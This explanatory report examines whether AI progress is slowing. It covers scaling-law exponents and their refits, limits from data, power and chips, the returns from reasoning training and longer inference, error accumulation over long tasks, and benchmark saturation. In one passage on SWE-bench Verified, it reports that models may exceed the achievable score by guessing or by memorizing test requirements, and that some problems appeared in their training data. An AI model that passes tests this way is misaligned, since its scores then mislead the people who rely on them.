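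If loss falls as C^−γ, where C is computation, halving the loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much computation. With an exponent of 0.1, that is 2^10, or 1,024 times as much. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, it is 2^20, or about a million times as much.

The Hoffmann formula needs one more step, because it has two shrinking terms. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. If a developer splits the computation between N and D in the best way, both terms shrink at the same rate as computation grows, with an exponent of αβ/(α + β). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.154, so halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 91 times the computation. The formula gives no way to halve the total loss.

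The constants needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted them without access to DeepMind's data, using 240 runs recovered from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these points badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The reported uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The refit gives E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind's other two methods did, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that this ratio of about 20 barely changes even though the published model sizes are ambiguous by up to 15%.

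| Fit | Exponent on computation | What it applies to | Computation needed to halve that | Fall in total loss from 100 times Chinchilla's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | the whole loss | 1,000,000 times | 21% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | loss above the floor | 91 times | about 6% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | loss above the floor | 49 times | about 4% |

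Kaplan's law has by far the smallest exponent but predicts the largest gain (last column), because it has no floor, so the whole loss can keep shrinking. The other two fits have larger exponents, but these apply to only about a tenth of the loss. An exponent of 0.05 is therefore not necessarily more pessimistic than one of 0.15, because the two are rates for different quantities.

### "Wall-free, for now"

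Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, use these small exponents to argue against scaling. In computer simulation, the field they both work in, a wall is formally the point where the exponent changes sign and extra resources make the answer worse. Rounding errors cause this when a simulation's grid becomes too fine. They accept that nothing similar has happened to language models, which they call "wall-free, for now", but object that improvement takes too many resources. A Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, has an exponent of 0.5, so cutting its error tenfold takes 100 times the samples, which scientists already consider slow. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi regard as generous to language models, the same cut takes ten billion times the resources. They conclude that no reasonable amount of growth will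 make language models reliable enough for science.

They also suggest a cause. A network learns by turning well-behaved inputs into outputs with many extreme values, and estimating extremes takes far more data than estimating averages. Larger data sets also contain more accidental correlations. Both ideas are plausible, but neither gives a number to compare with a measured exponent.

The headline figure of ten billion assumes a tenfold reduction in loss, which no predictor could achieve. By the Hoffmann formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.94. A tenth of that is 0.19, far below the 1.69 that even a perfect predictor would have.

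Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply to this objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, arguing that the floor, which they call a "pedestal", makes matters worse. As a model approaches the floor, the part of its loss that more resources can reduce becomes a small share of the total, so the effective exponent (the percentage fall in total loss for each 1% of extra resources) falls toward zero. The arithmetic is right. With Hoffmann's constants, the floor is larger than the size term in any model with more than about ten million parameters, and Chinchilla's effective exponent for computation is only about 0.02.

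But a small effective exponent could also mean that a model is succeeding, because the exponent shrinks as the loss nears the floor. Kaplan and colleagues suggested imagining a random string of tokens added to every passage. This would raise the model's total loss and lower its effective exponent without making it any worse at language. They proposed measuring the loss's distance from the floor instead, where even a small decrease might mean a significant gain in ability. Halving that distance takes 49 to 91 times the computation, which is a large increase but within the range of increases developers have made before.

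The 2026 paper's second argument, borrowed from Sharma and Kaplan, is that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. Succi and colleagues conclude that the exponent must be below 0.1 when d is above 40. But they introduce 4/d as a lower bound, so the exponent could still exceed 0.1.

Whether a 49-fold or 91-fold increase is sustainable depends on how fast the inputs grow. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a halving takes roughly three years. Epoch also estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed for a given loss about every eight months, which would bring the time for a halving under two years. Coveney and Succi leave out such improvements and so overstate the computation needed. They are right, though, that the requirement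 keeps multiplying, and that progress through scaling needs fourfold growth every year to keep the same pace.

### One exponent or many

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, doubts that a single exponent could settle the question. The paper treats a wall as specific to one task, one kind of system (a network design together with a way of training it), one resource and one range of budgets. Part of a system's error comes from patterns its design can never represent, so no budget can remove it. The rest comes from patterns the system could learn but hasn't yet.

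In Wang's worked example, the patterns form a list ranked by how much error each one removes. The system learns more of them as its budget grows, but it skips some. Suppose the unbroken run of learned patterns from the top of the list grows only as the fourth root of the budget. Wang proves that the exponent can still be anything from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how many useful patterns the system learns beyond the first gap. Halving the remaining error takes about 100 times the budget at an exponent of 0.15, but less than six times at 0.40.

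The proof applies to a simplified mathematical model. Wang has proposed, but not run, a test on real networks that would measure what a network has learned and use that to predict how its loss will fall. The proposal may also be impossible to refute, because a defender can respond to any flat curve by saying that some other system would have done better.

A weaker version already has support. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of experiments, because different conditions give different slopes. Hoffmann's own curves bend slightly as models get larger. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Hoffmann formula with a newer one on the same sets of training runs. The two do about equally well on the most distant predictions when fitted to one full set, but the Hoffmann formula's error on those predictions is about six times the newer one's when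 both are fitted to a smaller selection of those runs. Better exponents may also be possible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a theoretical data exponent of 0.5, compared with fitted values of 0.28 and 0.37. If developers could reach it, a halving would take about 29 times the computation instead of 49.

This is a problem for Coveney and Succi, who take exponents that one team measured on web text in 2020 and apply them to the accuracy of scientific work. They would need the exponent for that accuracy under current training methods, which nobody has published. It is equally a problem for anyone who extends the 2022 curve to 2030 and expects the loss to follow. Hoffmann's team fitted that curve to models with at most 16 billion parameters.

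### What a lower loss buys

The main reply to all arguments from exponents is that loss is not the same as capability. Chinchilla's predicted loss is less than 3% below Gopher's, but it scored over seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The gain was uneven. Chinchilla scored 46 to Gopher's 34 in college physics, but 32 to Gopher's 37 in college mathematics. Nobody could have predicted either result from a loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide apparently sudden changes in ability.

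Coveney and Succi partly concede this. They call loss a "pseudo-metric", note that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm, and say that reasoning models make loss an even weaker measure of performance. A small exponent therefore does not show that better reliability is out of reach. Errors on scientific tasks might fall faster or slower than loss, and Coveney and Succi do not measure them. They also have to explain why OpenAI's models improved fast between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while loss stayed nearly flat. Reasoning training and longer computation have their own scaling curves. But a falling loss, like OpenAI's since February 2026, does not guarantee that ability will grow either.

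The physicist Hemant Shukla treats the two as interchangeable in his essay *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025). He turns the Hoffmann law into a curve for accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, and finds that beyond a certain level, ten times the computation adds only a percentage point or two. He takes this as mathematical proof of a wall, but he uses 0.34, the exponent for model size, as the exponent for computation, which should be about 0.15. He also chose an S-curve, which has to flatten, for a test on which scores can't exceed 100%. Even his own figures support a less pessimistic conclusion than his. Going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the computation and halves the number of wrong answers, which is far less computation than halving the loss would take under any of the laws above.

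### How long the text lasts

The formulas assume that a developer can keep increasing N and D. The supply of D has had the most attention because Sutskever's argument about a single internet depends on it. In the standard estimate, *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes low-quality pages and already allows for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In a 2022 version, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They chose a later date partly because filtered web pages had turned out to be better training material than they had assumed.

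As a rough check, Hoffmann et al. project that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens, almost exactly the estimated stock, which would take about 1.75 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, they will reach 1.75 × 10²⁸ operations in about 2028.

Many developers will use the text faster than a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company whose model will answer billions of questions prefers to train a smaller one for longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

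Licensing improves the quality of training data more than it increases the quantity. A newspaper archive of ten million articles, at a thousand tokens each, would hold ten billion tokens, or about 0.003% of the estimated stock. Private messages and company documents contain much more text, but most of their owners have not agreed to share them.

Models can write synthetic training text with no obvious limit on quantity, but its quality is in doubt. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce nonsense. Other researchers have since found that keeping the human text in the mix largely prevents this. Synthetic data is safest where a computer can check it, as in programming and mathematics, and much harder to trust in history or legal advice. So the data shortage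 will probably affect some subjects much sooner than others.

Running out of text would also be less damaging than it sounds. The data term in the formula is the most loss that more text of the same kind could remove. For Chinchilla it was 0.16 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.08 with the refit. At 300 trillion tokens it falls to about 0.04 and 0.01. This extrapolates the formula hundreds of times beyond the data it was fitted to, so the exact values mean little. But if the law holds even roughly, models will get most of the benefit of ordinary text before it runs out.

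### Chips, power and money

Sevilla and colleagues compared the physical limits in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024). For each one they estimated the largest training run that it would allow by 2030 if the others did not get in the way. These are their central estimates:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | One site of 1 to 5 gigawatts, or linked sites drawing 2 to 45 |
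| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | The equivalent of about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 processors |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | Images and video supplement text |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³¹ | Some steps must wait for others to finish |

Power has the lowest central estimate, at about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. The ranges overlap heavily, so the order is less certain than it looks in the table. These estimates are also more than two years old. In August 2025 Epoch and EPRI, an American institute that does research for electricity companies, projected that the largest single training run would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 by 2030. The upper part of the 2030 range exceeds what Sevilla's group thought one site could supply, so developers would have to spread a run that large over several sites.

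The world generates plenty of electricity for this. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy and AI* (April 2025), estimated that data centers of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030. The 2030 figure is an average draw of about 108 gigawatts, and a 5-gigawatt training run would take less than a twentieth of that. Getting the power to one place in time is the difficulty. The IEA reported that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that about a fifth of planned data-center projects were at risk of delay. Its projection also makes the 190 gigawatts of planned data centers in Zitron's calculation look doubtful. Running continuously, they would use about 1,660 terawatt-hours a year, well above the IEA's 2030 projection for all data centers.

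Which limit developers reach first depends mainly on what can replace text as training data. If they keep to 20 tokens per parameter and have only public human text, they will run out of text first, around 2028, in runs about a tenth as large as power would allow by 2030. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need some 800 trillion tokens, which is within the range Villalobos and colleagues gave but well above their central figure. If images, video and synthetic data can fill the gap, power will be the first limit, around 2030. The second case seems more likely because developers already train on all three, although nobody outside the companies knows how useful a synthetic token is compared with a human-written one.

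Both cases assume that someone will pay. At the price per gigawatt that Zitron quotes, a 5-gigawatt site would cost $400 billion to $500 billion. A company could use the site for many training runs and for serving customers, so no single model has to earn back the full cost. But investors could refuse to fund it well before text or electricity runs short, and their decision will depend on revenue, which scaling laws don't predict.

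Suppose a developer trains a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation. With GPT-4's methods, the part of the model's loss above the floor would be between a fifth and a quarter of GPT-4's. After that, the largest runs could grow only as fast as new power stations and more efficient chips allowed, which is slower than fourfold a year. Loss would keep falling, but more slowly, so progress from pre-training would slow rather than plateau.

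## Experiments on reasoning training and longer computation

In late 2024, developers found that two uses of computation improved models more per dollar than additional pre-training: reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason, and longer reasoning when it answers. Most of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from these methods, so the argument about a wall depends on how much further they can improve models, which researchers have now partly measured.

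### Why developers moved their spending

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Tripling post-training therefore added only about 2% to the cost of a training run, while tripling pre-training would have nearly tripled it. Epoch AI argues that with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind of post-training to match a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

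Each new whole number in the GPT series had meant about 100 times more training computation. To continue this pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 instead used less training computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have applied the new reasoning training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suggests that it didn't have time. A larger model takes longer to work through practice problems, every experiment on it costs more, and good problems take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic was winning customers with models that were better at coding. Epoch AI is guessing at OpenAI's motives from outside, though its guesses fit what OpenAI released.

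The disappointment over GPT-5 is therefore no evidence about what a larger pre-training run would have achieved, because OpenAI did not release the result of one. OpenAI was not saving money, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and projected $9 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers.

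Epoch AI also predicted that the shift would reverse. It cites one estimate that the computation used for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would rise from 1% of the computation used for pre-training to 100% in eight months, and every further increase would then be expensive. Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

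### Reasoning training and its ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) is the largest published study of how this training scales. In its setup, the model gets a mathematics question with a known answer and writes 16 attempts, each up to about 14,000 tokens long. A program gives each attempt 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then subtracts the group's average from each score. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The procedure makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, then moves on to other questions.

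This method has weaknesses that pre-training lacks. When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. Questions therefore stop being useful as the model improves, and somebody has to supply harder ones. The model also gets only one right-or-wrong verdict for thousands of tokens, whereas pre-training corrects it at every token. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as predicting text.

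Khatri and colleagues, many of them working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) on such training, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They held back 1,000 questions for testing and fitted an S-curve to the share that the model got right:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, and C is the computation spent so far. A is the ceiling, the score that training would approach if it continued forever. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The paper's best recipe had a B of about 2. With that value, a model has made 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Under a pre-training law, the loss also approaches a floor, but far more slowly.

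The team fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. In a comparison with other developers' methods, their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61. Some flattening was inevitable because no score can exceed 1, but 0.61 is far enough below 1 to be a real finding about that model and those questions.

More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one early recipe, but made little difference to the same small model once the team had combined all its improvements. Letting the model reason for longer, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. So did training on more questions at once. Many other refinements that researchers had credited with better final results mainly helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

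Using a larger model made the biggest difference. Llama 4 Scout outperformed the small model after a sixth as much reinforcement learning, and its performance ceiling was much higher. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, ranks increasing model size as the most effective of the four ways to use more compute that the study tested.

Reinforcement learning levels off for a given model and set of questions. A developer can change both, but one of the best ways to raise the ceiling is to start from a larger pre-trained model. Reasoning training therefore adds to the value of pre-training and cannot replace it indefinitely. How the ceiling depends on pre-training is still unknown. Khatri and colleagues left that to future work, and they tested mainly on questions similar to the training ones. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines one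 of the smaller open questions, how to divide the computation spent on generating attempts.

### What longer reasoning buys

A model makes one pass through its network for each token it writes, and each pass takes roughly two operations per parameter. A model that answers at once has very few passes to work out the answer, while one that first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has 10,000 passes, each of which can use the intermediate results already written. A model can also make several separate attempts, after which a vote or a checking program picks one.

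The idea is old, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains why developers were slow to use it. Earlier models wrote too poorly for longer output to be useful, and users expected instant replies. Training is also mostly a one-time expense, whereas a company pays for longer answers every time. The paper's theory reproduces the pattern usually seen, in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time computation is multiplied by the same factor. If going from 40% to 50% takes ten times the tokens, going from 50% to 60% takes ten times as many again.

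In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a controlled test of six leading models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers gave the models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Whenever the working text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made five attempts at every task in which it learned whether each answer was right, and five in which it did not.

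The table shows the average gain from extending the usual budget. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens so that the rows can be compared.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
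| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows only a small gain because its usual token budget is already close to the extended one. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as level if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the range. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The researchers cannot tell whether the models lacked medical knowledge that more thinking could not supply, or whether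 the automated grader or the test setup was at fault.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving with larger budgets. In the institute's separate test on 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models solved more tasks, and more consistently, but did not always use fewer tokens. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's improvement over its predecessor, and a series of such tests could show a slowdown caused by the budget.

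The gains are less useful in practice than they look. An attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right, but only 9 when it wasn't, and a user with a hard question usually can't give that feedback. The FrontierMath result comes from just 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. But the experiments used one simple, general setup, so a developer who tailored the method to each task would probably do better.

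### Small errors and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy can be worth more than they seem. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each one right with probability p whatever happened before, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

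n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each extra nine in per-step accuracy makes the possible task ten times as long. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where he argued, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", that errors accumulate over a long answer. Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. The right-hand column partly supports LeCun, since an employer who needs 99 successes in 100 could trust the 99.9% model with only ten steps.

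When errors are rare, the formula also implies that doubling the task length n requires halving the error rate, because n is close to 0.69 divided by that rate. If errors per step fell in proportion to the part of pre-training loss above the floor, each doubling would take 49 to 91 times as much computation. Nobody has shown that errors do fall this way, and reasoning training may reduce them with much less computation. But task length can keep doubling at regular intervals only while the inputs or the methods also keep improving exponentially.

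The assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate fails even on simple tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The five largest of the seven open models in this experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its share of error-free runs would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

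To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the growing length of the text was a problem mainly for smaller ones. Planting wrong totals in the record lowered accuracy on later turns in both large and small models. The models made more errors after seeing what looked like their own mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong.

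The formula assumes that the first mistake ends the task, so self-conditioning cannot reduce n. It does more harm in ordinary work, where mistakes can often be corrected, because it makes recovery less likely. The formula is also too pessimistic when a model can recover. If a model writing software gets 99% of steps right and uses tests to catch and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, it performs like a model with 99.9% accuracy. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a model will fail a task that includes one step it cannot do, however reliable it is on the rest.

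Reasoning made a large difference when models had to add up many numbers in a single reply. Without it, even the largest models tested could not manage more than about six steps with 80% success. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in 9,750 steps, and Gemini one in 540. GPT-5 had disappointed many people that August, but few of them would have tested it on a task like this. Adding up numbers is far simpler than a real project, and the researchers consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

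### Who pays for the thinking

Ord's main objection is that these gains require steeply rising amounts of computation. He cites two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale of compute, the reinforcement learning line is half as steep as the inference line, so Ord calculates that going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He combines this with other researchers' estimates of how much training a given increase in inference compute can replace, and concludes that a developer would need about a million times more reinforcement learning to match the jump from one GPT generation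 to the next.

Developers could do this at first because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If pre-training compute is 1 and reinforcement learning starts at 0.01, a tenfold increase to 0.1 adds 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase adds 82%, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were already equal for Grok 4 in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind. He wrote that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

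That leaves longer reasoning, which costs money every time a model is used. Ord had already argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the improvement came from longer reasoning. In one example, reinforcement learning made it worthwhile to use chains of thought about 30 times as long, and the extra length helped more than the training itself. A user who wants the full improvement pays roughly 30 times as much per answer.

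In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepted much of this, including that the hardest new tasks often need more steps and so more computation. But it disputed how long the costs stay high. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The newer model costs more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

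Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord took his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and training methods have probably improved since. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best training recipe improved results more than twice as fast as an older standard method. An improvement that large in OpenAI's training would close the gap between Ord's two lines. But Khatri's group worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI, so the comparison shows only that the gap can change.

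Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Ord looks at the price of the best available performance, and Epoch AI at how the price of a given level of performance changes over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but also that much of the recent progress was possible only with more expensive models. If next year's hardest tasks would cost ten times as much as this year's at current prices, a five- to tenfold fall in prices would leave the bill somewhere between unchanged and doubled. Epoch AI admits that the fall may slow, and that benchmarks overstate the ability of the small, cheap models behind part of it.

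It also matters why computing costs are rising. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates paying more for the same task from paying more because the task is larger. Only the first is a price increase. In an analysis of METR's data, Redwood Research found that leading models do tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. If half of the attempts fail, the cost per success is nearer 6%, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded, but that is still cheap.

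This is the best answer to Ord's worry that people will soon be unable to afford what models can do, which he extended to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* It doesn't settle whether there will be enough chips. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models. Demand could exceed that. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* says a shortage is likely if trends continue, and predicts that it would raise the price of the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones.

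### A limit postponed

The new methods postponed a limit on what developers can achieve with more computation, but did not remove it. Developers could expand reinforcement learning cheaply only while it was a tiny part of the total cost, and they can use that advantage only once for a given size of pre-training run. Longer reasoning yields steady gains only if the computation keeps multiplying. More generally, Ord pointed out in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that gains can't go on forever if they depend on exponentially growing inputs.

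But developers can repeat the postponement by training a larger base model. Ord underrated this possibility in his 2025 essay because he assumed that pre-training had stalled. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss from February 2026 is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast of a return to larger runs, but doesn't prove it. A stronger base model raises the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, and if pre-training costs ten times as much, last year's budget for reinforcement learning is again a small share of the total. Each repetition makes the whole process much more expensive, so the cycle will end when developers run out of money, chips or power.

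For some kinds of work, the limit may hardly have moved. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Ord has since asked whether a model gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the hours. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from more than 600 times the tokens, and no comparable experiment has measured how much doctors would improve with extra time.

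## Test scores and trend lines of released models

Scores on HealthBench stopped rising either because the models had reached a limit or because something was wrong with the test. The same doubt applies to any benchmark whose scores level off. The test may be saturated, or it may contain faulty questions for which right answers are marked wrong. Either problem flattens the scores even if the models are still improving.

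### Tests that are full or faulty

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having programmers screen an older set of real software problems and keep 500 that seemed fair. A model has to repair each program, and hidden tests then check its code. When the benchmark launched, GPT-4o solved about 33% of the problems. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8%, and the leading scores had bunched together. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, although their scores spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

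OpenAI published an audit that same month which may explain much of the bunching. Its staff examined 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly could have scored only about 84%. A model that scores well above that may have met the tests' requirements by guessing or by memorizing them. OpenAI found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

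The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI launched the test with 50 problems, then published a corrected version with 43 in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different problem sets, but this can't explain the gain. Even if Epoch AI had dropped seven fair problems that Astra would have failed, Astra would have solved 42 of 50, or 84%. Scores on this test will now be flat even if models keep improving, because they have almost no room to rise.

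Many other tests have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. It calls the result stagnation when the scores are indistinguishable at a lower level. Stagnation could come from the models, random noise or faults in the test. Of the two, only stagnation could be evidence that models have stopped improving.

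But the index behind the count of 29 does not separate the two. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the expected random error in that gap. It equals 1 when the five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out, whether they score around 95% or around 25%.

The index can also make a test look more saturated than it is. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the random error as if a test with n questions had only √n, so 500 questions count as about 22. If the best model scores 80% on a 500-question test and the fifth scores 70%, the index is 0.55, which they class as moderate saturation. With all 500 questions counted, that gap would be far too large to be chance, and the index would be practically zero. When they recalculated with the full test sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks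 changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class out of five, so "nearly half" is a rough figure.

Akhtar and colleagues' comparisons between benchmarks are more useful. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Saturation was somewhat more common among older tests, at 54.5% of those over five years old and 42.9% of those under two, but the difference could be chance. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer, and the paper cites ARC-AGI, the puzzles on which o3 did so well in 2024. But the original ARC-AGI puzzles have since become saturated too. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% on them for Claude Opus 5.

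### Small models and large ones

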